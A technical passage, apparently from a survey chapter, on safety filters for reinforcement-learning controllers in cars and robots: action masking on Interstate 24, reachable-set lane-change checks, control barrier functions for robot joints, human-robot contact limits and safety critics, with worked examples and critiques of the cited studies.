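Action masking has also been used on a public road since 8 March 2024, for speed-limit signs rather than cars. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned policy that sets 67 signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Every 30 seconds, the policy picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign. American rules allow the limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach a jam. If the next sign along the road shows 40, the mask removes 60 and 70 from the options.

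The reward already encouraged gradual drops, but the policy could still break the rule in testing, so the researchers added the mask. Separate safety guards then correct the chosen limits. One caps them at the legal maximum for that stretch, and another removes isolated peaks, turning a sequence of 30, 60, 50 into 30, 30, 50.

The system had made about 10 million decisions by the end of April 2024, and up to 98% of them needed no correction from the guards. The 98% figure may not count options that the mask had already removed. Even at 98%, the guards would have changed about 200,000 decisions, which is too many to leave uncorrected if each could cause a crash.

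### One lane change, checked with reachable sets

A lane change takes several seconds, and what other drivers will do in that time can't be predicted with certainty. The filter can compute each other vehicle's reachable set, which is every position it could occupy at each moment, given limits on its speed, acceleration and steering. If the car's path never overlaps these sets, the car won't collide with any vehicle that stays within those limits.

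Suppose the learning car is travelling at 25 metres per second behind a slower lorry. The policy proposes moving into the left lane, which takes 4 seconds at constant speed. The filter has to consider three vehicles:

- The lorry is 50 metres ahead at 20 metres per second and could brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the car abandons the lane change, it has to be able to stop behind the lorry. With a response time of half a second and the same braking, it needs about 31 metres. The gap shrinks below that only as the lane change ends.
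- A car in the left lane is 40 metres ahead at 25 metres per second and could brake at 8. The learning car needs about 26 metres to stop behind it, so this check passes too.
- Another car in the left lane is 30 metres behind at 30 metres per second and could accelerate at 2.

The table shows the gap between the learning car and the car behind it, with a second starting distance for comparison. A negative gap means the learning car's path overlaps the reachable set of the car behind.

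| Time | Starts 30 m behind, steady speed | Starts 30 m behind, worst case | Starts 70 m behind, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 30 m | 70 m |
| 1 s | 25 m | 24 m | 64 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 16 m | 56 m |
| 3 s | 15 m | 6 m | 46 m |
| 4 s | 10 m | −6 m | 34 m |

From 30 metres, the overlap begins after about 3.5 seconds, so the filter removes the lane change from the list. The car stays in its lane, slows to 20 metres per second behind the lorry and tries again at the next step. Once the faster car has passed, the filter can allow the lane change.

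If the car behind starts 70 metres away, the lane change passes the check, but the filter also has to check what happens afterwards. By the end of the lane change, the car behind could be travelling at 38 metres per second. If its driver takes another second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by a further 24 metres, to about 10 metres.

Hanna Krasowski, Xiao Wang and Matthias Althoff trained a lane-changing policy with this kind of check in 2020, using recordings of real highway traffic. When no option was safe, a verified fail-safe controller took over. The trained agents caused no collisions in training or testing. This result doesn't rule out collisions caused by other cars, because a car that replays a recording can't react to the learning car and may run into it from behind.

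Wang and Althoff later developed this approach into online reachability analysis, in which the car computes the sets while driving because nobody could list every arrangement of traffic in advance.

### Letting a planner carry out the decision

If a filter only accepts or rejects proposals, the policy still has to work out how to brake and steer. In another design, the policy only decides what to do, and a model-predictive planner works out the details. The planner searches for the best sequence of movements over the next few seconds, subject to a set of constraints. It carries out only the first movement, then plans again from the car's new position.

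For example, a policy at an intersection might decide to cross before another car arrives. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second and has to cover 39 metres to get clear. If the other car arrives in 3 seconds, the car must accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, which is within its limit of 3. If the other car arrives in 2.5 seconds, the car would have to accelerate at about 4.5, so the planner has no permitted plan for crossing first. The planner then overrules the policy and brakes to let the other car go first.

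In an early version from 2019, Tommy Tram, Ivo Batkovic, Mohammad Ali and Jonas Sjöberg combined a learned decision-maker with a model-predictive planner at simulated intersections, where the other drivers had a range of preset behaviours and intentions. The planner shortened the training episodes and raised the success rate compared with a different low-level controller.

In SRMPC, a method from 2025, the planner tries to follow a reference path produced by constrained reinforcement learning. Training keeps the path's expected constraint violations low, and the planner can then enforce limits at every step. If the path passes too close to a parked van, the planner can steer farther from the van. However, such planners usually search near the reference path, so if it leads to the wrong side of an obstacle, the planner may find no safe route even if one exists on the other side.

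Integrated decision and control, introduced by Yang Guan, Shengbo Eben Li and colleagues in 2021, reverses the roles. A conventional program first draws several candidate paths, considering only fixed features such as lanes. Following each path closely while avoiding moving traffic is a constrained optimisation problem. Solving these problems many times a second takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two networks in advance to approximate the solutions. One network selects a path and the other steers and accelerates along it.

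The system reportedly computed about ten times as fast as its baselines, and it was also tested in a physical car on real roads. The drawback of using networks to gain this speed is that they always output some action, safe or not, whereas a planner that finds no safe path can report this and trigger a fallback. A road test can show that the networks run fast enough in a real car, but establishing how often they break a limit takes far more driving.

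### The Interstate 24 test

In November 2022, the university-led CIRCLES project tested a learned controller in about 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour. The controller was meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly halts and restarts for no visible reason. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the largest test of traffic-smoothing automated vehicles up to 2023.

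The learned controller operated the adaptive cruise control of a Nissan Rogue, setting a maximum speed and one of three following gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. It did not control the steering, and Nissan's system determined how hard the car accelerated or braked.

The policy received a signal when there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to it. Leaving out the distance let the researchers use many more cars. The policy also received a target speed from a central server, which estimated traffic further along the road from average speeds that were about three minutes old.

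The controller had two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. In simulations of free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network slowed traffic by at least 27%, so the researchers used it only in congestion.

#### The safety wrapper

An earlier version of the controller set the acceleration directly and needed its own failsafe. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule. With v as the car's speed and u as the lead car's, both in metres per second, the failsafe brakes at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap falls to:

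6 × (v × 34/30 + 1 − u)

The formula deliberately exaggerates the car's own speed. Otherwise, the required gap between two cars at equal speeds would be zero, rather than 30 metres when both travel at 30 metres per second. A second wrapper makes the car accelerate if it falls more than 120 metres or 6 seconds behind, whichever is further.

The failsafe described by Lichtlé and colleagues doesn't prevent a collision in every emergency stop, although they write that it prevents collisions. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the following car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, a 30-metre gap is enough only if the lead car brakes no harder than 3.75 metres per second squared. Lichtlé and colleagues note that they chose the failsafe's numbers by rule of thumb and that they add another safety wrapper on physical cars.

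For the 100-car test, the researchers relied on the Nissan's stock cruise control to keep a safe gap. They also clipped the speed that the network requested, first to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. At 50 mph, for example, a request for 70 became 55 and a request for 25 became 35. The researchers added the first limit for comfort after feedback from drivers.

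#### How many cars ran the learned controller

The number of cars running the learned controller changed from day to day, though later descriptions often give it as 100. The table uses the schedule from Jang and colleagues.

| Day | Cars with the learned controller | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, while more than 80 used standard cruise control | Slow cruise-control response; speed request of 59 mph at a full stop |
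| Tuesday | 8, with the main fleet off the road because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80, plus 10 trying out changes | Some eastbound cars classed as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80, plus 10 trying out changes | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 | None listed |

Not every automated car in the experiment used reinforcement learning. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, describe a Toyota RAV4 that ran a conventional, model-based controller on Wednesday, and they count it as one of the 100 vehicles.

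Every car had a human driver, who steered because the automation controlled only speed. The project trained 170 drivers. In the Toyota, a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the controller on a computer. If another car cut in closely or the lead car braked very hard, the controller could disengage, and the driver would take over.

The problems in the table show the value of a separate safety system. The learned controller repeatedly received wrong or missing information from the server and the direction estimate, but Nissan's cruise control kept its distance without using either source. A request for 59 mph while the car was stopped raised only the maximum speed, so the car would still wait for the vehicle in front. If the cruise control had failed to detect that vehicle, the same request could have sent the car into it.

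#### What the researchers measured

276 cameras recorded the path of every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road. Jang and colleagues compared traffic close behind the test cars with traffic further back. Close behind, speeds varied less and vehicles used less fuel at any given moment. On Friday, a measure of how widely speeds and accelerations varied in slower traffic was 10.23 within 300 metres of a test car, 29% lower than the 14.40 measured between 300 and 600 metres.

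These results suggest that the cars smoothed traffic, but nobody knows how traffic would have flowed without them. Average speeds were lower close behind the test cars. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second, but not necessarily less per mile, so part of the apparent saving may come from lower speeds. Jang and colleagues also compare Friday with Tuesday, which they treat as a day without automated cars, but the weather was bad that Tuesday and their schedule lists eight cars with the learned controller that day.

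The simulated results are clearer. With 4% of cars automated, the deployed controller raised average fuel economy in a stop-and-go wave from 37.9 miles per gallon to between 46.0 and 49.2, depending on the version of the speed planner. It made almost no difference in free-flowing traffic.

The Toyota's conventional controller also reduced speed variance, which was 52% lower in traffic up to 400 metres behind the car than in traffic ahead. The effect faded with distance, and over 1,400 metres the variance behind was 5% higher. The comparison covers only one car passing through one wave, so it can't show whether learning works better or worse than a conventional design.

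These measurements concern only traffic flow and fuel. They don't show whether the learned controller made driving safer, or how often Nissan's cruise control prevented one of the controller's mistakes.

### When caution blocks the car

A filter that allows for worst-case behaviour by other drivers may never permit a lane change in dense traffic. Suppose every vehicle in the lane-change example travels at 25 metres per second. The learning car needs 26 metres to the vehicle ahead. It also needs 28 metres to the vehicle behind, whose driver might accelerate for the full 4 seconds, take another second to respond and then brake. With 5 metres for the learning car itself, the gap between the other two vehicles must be at least 59 metres. If drivers in that lane follow each other 1.5 seconds apart, the gaps are only about 38 metres, and the filter rejects them all.

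The car merely stays behind a lorry on an ordinary stretch of road, but on a slip road it might have to stop at the end of the lane, which creates a new danger for the cars behind it.

One remedy is to assume that other drivers behave reasonably. If the driver behind does not accelerate towards a car that is already moving over, the required gap falls to about 31 metres plus a safety margin, which can fit into 38 metres. The guarantee then does not cover a driver who does accelerate. As with the braking rates in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, someone has to decide which behaviour the car must be prepared for.

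Checking the manoeuvre in stages keeps more of the safety guarantee. The car first moves towards the lane marking and can still return to the centre of its own lane. At each step, the filter has to check only the next moment and the way back. If the driver behind slows down to make room, the new measurement reduces that vehicle's reachable set and the car can continue; otherwise, it returns. The car can therefore merge in more situations, but it still needs a sufficient gap before it goes too far to turn back.

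### Errors in what the filter measures

A filter can be mathematically correct and still approve an action that causes a crash if its measurements are wrong. In the lane-change example, if the measured speed of the car behind is 2 metres per second too low, that car will be 8 metres closer after 4 seconds than the filter predicted. Engineers can enlarge the reachable set to cover errors of a known size. This doesn't help with a motorcycle that the sensors miss, because the filter computes no set for it.

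Hayat and colleagues had this problem several times on Interstate 24, when the Toyota's front sensor lost the car ahead. A hill, a bend or the radar's limited range can cause this. Their controller calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time if the lead car braked as hard as possible. Suppose the learning car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the lead car at 8, the lead car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the true gap is 20 metres. The safe speed is then about 19 metres per second. If a lost signal makes the gap look like 80 metres, the calculated safe speed rises to 29.

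When the radar lost the lead car, the researchers kept using the last measured gap and speed. But if that speed was low, the car could fall so far behind that the radar never found the lead car again, so they gradually increased the assumed gap until the signal returned. This gets the car moving again, but it also makes the car speed up towards a vehicle that it can't detect and that may have stopped.

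A filter can use different sensors from the policy, so that one sensor fault doesn't affect both. It can also assume that a vehicle might emerge from any area the sensors can't see. This assumption is safer, but it enlarges the reachable sets and makes the car more likely to get stuck in dense traffic.

### Policies that lean on the filter

If a filter always prevents crashes, the policy gets no training signal to avoid them. It may drive right up to the limit and rely on the filter to brake, which makes the ride jerky and leaves no protection if the filter fails.

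In a mild example from the development of the Interstate 24 controller, the third version learned in simulation to keep the largest gap that the second wrapper allowed, because large gaps absorb waves and save fuel. These gaps were harmless to the car, but they reduced traffic flow and encouraged other drivers to cut in. The researchers added a small penalty for long gaps, and the next version kept more reasonable distances.

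They also penalised the policy whenever a wrapper overrode it. In the version that Lichtlé and colleagues describe, the penalty was 0.6 per step, a weight they found by trying many combinations of settings. The need for such tuning is a familiar weakness of fixed penalties, and the penalty didn't solve the problem immediately. The first version of the controller learned to crash in simulation, because its reward was negative at every step and a crash ended the losses. The second version had a penalty for leaving the permitted range of gaps, but it still crashed. The crashes stopped only with the third version, which looked further ahead and whose reward included the fuel used by the 24 cars behind.

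A stronger test is to switch off the filter in simulation and count the crashes. A policy that rarely needs correcting should still drive fairly safely. However, a policy trained only with the filter on has had no training in the situations the filter prevented, and may behave erratically in them.

Developers can also report how often the filter intervenes, preferably for each type of situation. The policy that sets the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 runs day and night, and there is little to correct when the road is empty. A policy could therefore be corrected rarely on average but often in heavy traffic.

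## Correcting a robot's commands as it moves

A car's filter can reject a lane change and keep the car in its lane. A robot's policy commands many joints at once, so rejecting the whole command because one joint is too fast would disturb all the others, which could make a walking robot fall. Many robot filters therefore change the command as little as possible. They often use a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a machine may approach the edge of its safe states.

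### One joint near its limit

A control barrier function h is non-negative in safe states. For a joint with a speed limit of 2 radians per second, h can be 2 − v, where v is the current speed. The filter allows h to shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it:

rate of change of h ≥ −λh

The gain λ sets how abruptly the joint may approach its limit. Since h falls exactly as fast as the joint speeds up, the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

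acceleration ≤ λ(2 − v)

With a gain of 10 and a current speed of 1.8, the joint may accelerate at no more than 10 × 0.2, or 2 radians per second squared.

| Current speed (rad/s) | What the filter allows (rad/s²) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Acceleration of at most 10 |
| 1.8 | Acceleration of at most 2 |
| 2.0 | No acceleration |
| 2.1 | Braking at 1 or harder |

If the policy's commands stay above this, the gap between the joint's speed and the limit shrinks by about 63% every tenth of a second. The speed approaches 2 radians per second without exceeding it.

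For a position limit, which has to allow for stopping distance, the condition combines the speed with the remaining distance s to the end of the range. A common form is:

acceleration ≤ −λv + (λ²/4)s

Suppose the joint is moving toward its limit at 0.5 radians per second and the gain is again 10. When it is 0.3 radians from the limit, it may accelerate at up to 2.5 radians per second squared. At 0.1 radians, it must brake at 2.5 or more. If it were moving at 1 radian per second at that distance, the formula would require braking at 7.5. The required braking decreases as the joint slows, however, and a joint that braked only as hard as required would pass the limit after 0.2 seconds. The guarantee therefore holds only if the joint's initial speed is low enough for its distance from the limit.

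### Finding the closest permitted command

When a robot has many joints and limits, the filter solves an optimisation problem called a quadratic program. It finds the command with the smallest squared difference from the policy's command, among all commands that meet the limits.

Suppose two joints both swing a robot's hand towards its body, and a barrier function for self-collision limits the sum of their accelerations to 2. The policy outputs accelerations of 3 and 1. The quadratic program minimizes the squared change, so it subtracts 1 from each, giving 2 and 0, a squared change of 2. Cutting only the first joint's acceleration would give 1 and 1, a squared change of 4. If the policy had output 1 and 0.5, the filter would have changed nothing.

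Sometimes no command meets every limit. For example, the position limit might require a joint to brake at 7.5 radians per second squared when its motor can produce only 5. The program is then infeasible, and the robot needs another rule for choosing its next command.

The guarantee also assumes that the joint accelerates as commanded. Suppose an unexpected load adds 1 radian per second squared. At the speed limit, the filter commands zero acceleration, but the joint still speeds up. At 2.1 radians per second, the filter commands enough braking to cancel the disturbance, so the joint exceeds the limit by at most about 0.1 radians per second. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound, which is the disturbance divided by the gain. For the position limit, the corresponding overshoot is 0.04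 radians, or about 2 degrees. An engineer who knows the largest disturbance can calculate the maximum overshoot and set the filter's limit that far below the real one.

### The same filter on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues built a filter, Acc-CBF-QP, that limits joint position, speed and torque and prevents the robot from hitting itself. It needs a model of the robot but no retraining of the policy. They tried two versions, one that stays as close as possible to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the accelerations those torques should produce.

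The filter was first added to a published policy, trained without safety limits, for the Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints. The arm moved back and forth between two targets 20 centimetres apart. The filter had no measurable effect on this motion, and statistical tests put any added deviation below half a millimetre. The arm was then started from a posture different from the one used in training. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and the arm shut itself down, but either version of the filter kept the arm within its limits.

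The harder test used the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. Its walking policy was trained with Constraints as Terminations, which reduces later reward after a violation. The table shows violations per second on the physical robot, measured over about a minute for each setting.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torques | Filter, closest accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
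| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The drop from 10.04 to 0.80 is a 92% reduction, but nearly all of it comes from fewer torque violations, which a simple cap on the command should also remove. The change in joint speed violations is much less convincing, since one version of the filter reduced them by about 15 over the minute and the other increased them by about 16. Training covered torque limits but not joint speed limits, so only the torque result is evidence that the training method failed at something it was meant to do.

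The remaining violations probably come from errors in the filter's model. The real H1's mass differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model as well as they could by adding known masses. They also used a disturbance observer, a program that estimates unexplained forces from the robot's measured motion. Its estimate lags when a foot strikes the ground, which they think contributed to the excess joint speeds. In simulation, where the model was accurate, neither version of the filter allowed any violations in the same test.

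#### Fast walking and uneven ground

Muraccioli and colleagues ran their riskier tests only in simulation, with 200 trials per controller. In one test, they commanded the H1 to walk fast on flat ground, using a policy trained with smaller margins between the ankles. Each trial ended when the robot fell or clearly broke a limit, or after 60 seconds.

Without the filter, 84% of runs ended with a joint past its limit and 16% with a self-collision, after a median of 2.59 seconds. The filter prevented all of these violations, but every run ended in a fall, after a median of 3.10 seconds with the torque version and 2.96 seconds with the acceleration version.

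The filter does not seem to have improved the robot's balance. When the unfiltered policy was allowed to keep running after violations until the robot fell, it lasted about as long as the filtered one. None of the filter's limits concerns balance, so it was not designed to prevent falls, although a falling humanoid is far more dangerous to a person nearby than a knee bent one degree past its limit.

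On uneven ground, the quadratic program was infeasible in about 5% of cases with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. When this happened, the researchers either damped the joints' motion or went back to the policy's own command with capped torque. Neither fallback has the filter's guarantee, and the choice between them made no significant difference to how long the robot lasted.

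Every controller lasted a median of 10 to 11 seconds on this ground. Without the filter, 79% of runs ended with a joint past its limit, while 42% to 53% of runs with the filter ended in falls. Very few runs reached the time limit, so most of the other filtered runs must still have ended with a broken limit or a collision.

### Arms near people

Protecting people is much easier with a fixed arm because it can safely stop. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) observes that safety methods for robot arms often rely on braking and on features of the particular robot instead of general tools such as barrier functions.

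Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a filter of this kind. The policy chooses a new target posture five times a second, while the filter checks the motion 250 times a second:

1. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of motion towards the target, followed by a stopping motion that brakes along the same path.
2. It encloses every place the robot's links could be during that time in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
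3. It encloses every place the person's body parts could reach in the same way, assuming that no part moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If no robot capsule touches a human capsule before the arm has stopped, the arm carries out the next step. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check.

The arm always has a verified stopping motion ready, so the proof works like the one for a car with a stored fallback. In this setup, a joint takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop from full speed. A person's hand can move about 45 centimetres in that time, so the arm has to start braking while the person is still well out of reach.

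In simulation, a policy trained without the filter had a dangerous collision with a person in about 20% of runs to random targets. With the filter, there were no dangerous collisions during or after training. Both policies reached the target about 65% of the time. In about 10% of runs with the filter, the simulated person walked into the stopped arm, which is safe under the method's definition. The simulated person's movements came from a single recording, shifted slightly in time and position, so the person never reacted to the arm.

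#### Allowing harmless contact

Stopping before every possible contact wastes a lot of time when people and robots share a table. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the robot arm keep moving if its kinetic energy is too low to injure the body part it might hit.

The energy limit depends on whether the robot could clamp the person against a table or another part of the arm. When a tool with an edge strikes a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move away and 0.02 joules if the tool could clamp it. For a robot that acts like a 4.3-kilogram mass at the point of contact, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. The filter, called SARA shield, uses reachable sets to work out whether clamping is possible, and therefore how much the arm has to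 slow down.

To measure how much each safety method slows a robot arm, the researchers recorded six people doing tabletop tasks beside a stopped robot. They then simulated how far an arm would move along a pick-and-place path under each safety method, compared with one without any.

| Method | Motion completed | Proven safe under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
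| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

On a physical Schunk arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the motion, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. The researchers also made the arm collide with a force sensor and a pendulum, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

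These results are strong, but the arm followed a preset path. The safety check works with any source of commands, but a learned policy might move towards people more often and lose more time. The proof requires the person's position to be tracked within a known error, which these tests did with a motion-tracking system. It also assumes that nobody moves towards the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second or actively moves into a harmful contact, so it does not cover a person who stumbles head first into the arm.

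*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot whose developers used the same kind of energy analysis. In the zone near people, the robot ran at 70% of its normal speed, which met the limits for hands, arms and torso. Meeting the limit for the head and face would have required slowing it to about 43%. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the robot had more than two and a half times the energy allowed for a blow to the head. The developers considered such a blow unlikely because the robot stays below 1.2 metres, although a worker might bend down. They could lower the speed by changing one setting, without retraining.

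### A filter for a robot that follows instructions

The filters for arms and humanoids receive measured positions of joints and people. A VLA works from camera images, so a filter for it first has to find the obstacles. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
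2. A second model draws a box around that object in the image, and depth cameras turn the box into a cloud of points in space.
3. The program discards stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper.
4. A barrier function based on the distance between the ellipsoids limits how fast the gripper may approach, and a quadratic program finds the closest permitted command.

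Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the robot's way. They added it to π0.5, a VLA, without retraining the model. The table covers the tests in which the gripper could both move and rotate.

| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, all runs | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Tasks completed, long tasks only | 54.3% | 46.3% |

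The filter prevented many collisions and raised the overall completion rate, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles over onto or in front of its target. The robot still collided in 31% of runs, even though Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle.

The proof assumes that the program has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. If the vision-language model names the milk carton when the gripper is about to hit a glass, the filter protects the carton. The clean-up step can also break the assumption, because it always discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and some of these may belong to the handle of a mug. In either case, the barrier function can stay positive throughout a collision because it measures the distance to the wrong shape. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit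 things.

The robot completed fewer long tasks with the filter than without it. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can take the gripper to positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones. The model may then behave erratically and fail to return to its task. They also tried AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, where it avoided obstacles that π0.5 alone hit, but they give no collision or success rates for that test.

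### Constrain during training or filter at run time?

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should keep its filter after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue for removing it. A policy may depend on its filter or behave too cautiously, and the filter needs computing time and accurate measurements, which are scarce on a humanoid.

Their method uses a barrier function in two ways during training in simulation. A filter corrects each unsafe action before the simulated robot carries it out, and the reward penalises the policy for proposing it, much as the Interstate 24 researchers penalised their policy when it was overridden. In their strongest test, a physical Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a run-time filter, under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. However, their safety proof covers only filtered motion in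 a simplified model, so nothing guarantees that the policy will stay within the limits once the filter is removed.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue for keeping the filter on during both training and use, mainly by proving that a perfect filter need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually earn. Such a filter replaces an action only if the action would take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

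The proof treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. The robot acts safely whatever the policy proposes, so training becomes an ordinary problem without constraints. A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so every safe behavior is still available, including the best one. In simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the finished policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter.

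The main question is how close a real filter comes to a perfect one. For a humanoid on rough ground, engineers can at best approximate the largest safe set. If a filter is too strict, it blocks safe actions, and the proof no longer rules out a loss of performance. That loss can be large. The arm near people completed 59.2% of the motion with one filter and 92.6% with another, though both filters had the same kind of safety proof. If a filter is too lax or its model is wrong, it lets some violations through, as happened on the H1.

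The proof also concerns only what a policy can eventually learn, not how quickly. Thumm and Althoff found that the policy without a filter learned slightly faster when the targets were random. But when a person blocked the direct route, it never learned to get past them, while the filtered policy did.

Computing time is a weak argument against filters for joint limits. Acc-CBF-QP took about 0.35 milliseconds of each 2.5-millisecond cycle on the H1, and the optimisation in AEGIS took about as long. The need for accurate measurements is a much stronger argument, because a filter that relies on cameras can misjudge where the obstacles are. A policy that relies on the same cameras can make the same mistake, but training can expose the policy to imperfect measurements.

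Muraccioli and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for run-time filters, since their H1 policy was trained with torque limits but still broke them about nine times a second on the physical robot. A run-time filter also lets engineers change a limit without retraining, for example when the robot gets a sharper tool. But the researchers compared their filter with only one training method, and they acknowledge that it still needs to be tested against others, such as Constrained Policy Optimization.

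Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, make a broader comparison in four simulated tasks, but the requirement is that the robot reach a goal. Their program switches between a learned policy and a slower controller known to reach it. They compare this program with policies trained using a Lagrange multiplier and report that the program reached the goal as often as possible. The program does nothing to keep the robot within its limits on the way there.

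The better approach depends on the limit. For torque and joint angles, which the robot can measure or calculate itself, a run-time filter takes little computation and is better supported by evidence. Balance depends on where the robot puts its feet over several steps, so the policy has to learn it in training. A filter that corrects one command at a time can't make up for a policy that makes the robot walk too fast. Learning on a constraint manifold, where the policy can choose only motions that already meet the limits, falls between the two approaches.

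Training with the filter and then keeping it on, as Oh and colleagues recommend, could also help with the problem AEGIS had on long tasks, because the policy would already have practised from the unusual positions the filter creates. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect that the timing matters, because a filter added early in training may restrict exploration too much and one added late may have little left to correct, but they have not yet tested either.

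## Learning on the physical machine

Most of the policies described so far learned in simulation or from recordings, even if they later ran on hardware. Crashes in simulation damage nothing, so engineers need a good reason to let a physical machine learn by trial and error. One reason is that a policy can perform much worse on the machine than in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-joint KUKA arm to shoot an air hockey puck into the opponent's goal. The policy scored on 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the physical table.

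The physical arm still hit the puck hard, but scoring requires a precise angle, and small errors in the simulated motion of the arm and puck spoiled its aim. The table's air flow was also uneven, so pucks drifted more on the right side than on the left. An engineer could measure the air flow and add it to the simulator, but would have to repeat the work for every table, and friction and motor wear also change over time.

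Learning on hardware is dangerous because the robot has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Every update also produces a new policy that nobody has tested. Training with an expected-cost budget gives little protection, since the policy often exceeds the budget until late in training. Failures also interrupt learning. In an example from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a robot knocks over a milk carton in a fridge, and someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can try again.

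### Blocking risky actions with a safety critic

The safety critic in Recovery RL estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. It learns from this rule, where c is 1 if the robot is already in a failed state and 0 otherwise:

risk = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected risk at the next step

The discount γ makes distant failures count less. On a physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.55 and treated any risk above 0.05 as too high. An action certain to cause a collision at the next step has a risk of 0.55, which falls to 0.30 if the collision is two steps away and to just over 0.05 if it is five. An accurate critic would therefore flag a certain collision five steps ahead. It would also flag a 10% chance of a collision at the next step, but not a 9% chance. A higher γ gives earlier warning, but if it is too high, the critic rates so many states as risky that it no longer separates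 safe from unsafe ones.

The simplest way to use a critic is to reject risky actions and let the policy propose others until one passes. Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues did this in their 2020 method, SQRL. The method needs another rule for when every proposed action is too risky.

Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, let the robot go back and try another way. Their robot learns a household task from a single video of a person doing it:

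1. The program divides the video into steps, such as opening a drawer, and converts the person's movements into robot movements.
2. The robot samples variations on each movement, and the safety critics rate them.
3. It carries out the variation with the lowest risk. A vision-language model then checks whether the step is complete.
4. If every variation is too risky, the robot reverses its last action and tries a different one. After 50 actions without finding a safe way forward, it returns to the start of the grasp and holds the object differently.

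Each critic estimates the risk of one type of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip, and the method uses the highest estimate. Bahety and colleagues trained the critics in simulation because a physical robot would have had to cause all these failures to learn from them.

In tests, SafeMimic controlled a Tiago++, a wheeled robot with arms, in seven tasks such as loading an oven and wiping a whiteboard. It completed each task in at least two of five trials. A human observer marked 0.6% of its actions as unsafe, compared with 14.2% when the robot explored without critics. The lower rate is still about one unsafe action in 170, so the observer was needed. The critics also blocked some safe actions.

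Bahety and colleagues trained another network on the robot's successful attempts, which reduced the number of exploratory actions in later attempts by up to 67%.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

When a robot is already heading for an obstacle, a safety method needs to supply a good alternative action as well as block the unsafe one. Recovery RL therefore trains a task policy to maximize the reward and a separate recovery policy only to reduce the critic's estimate of risk.

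1. Before training, engineers record examples of failures, for instance by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. The critic and the recovery policy learn from these recordings.
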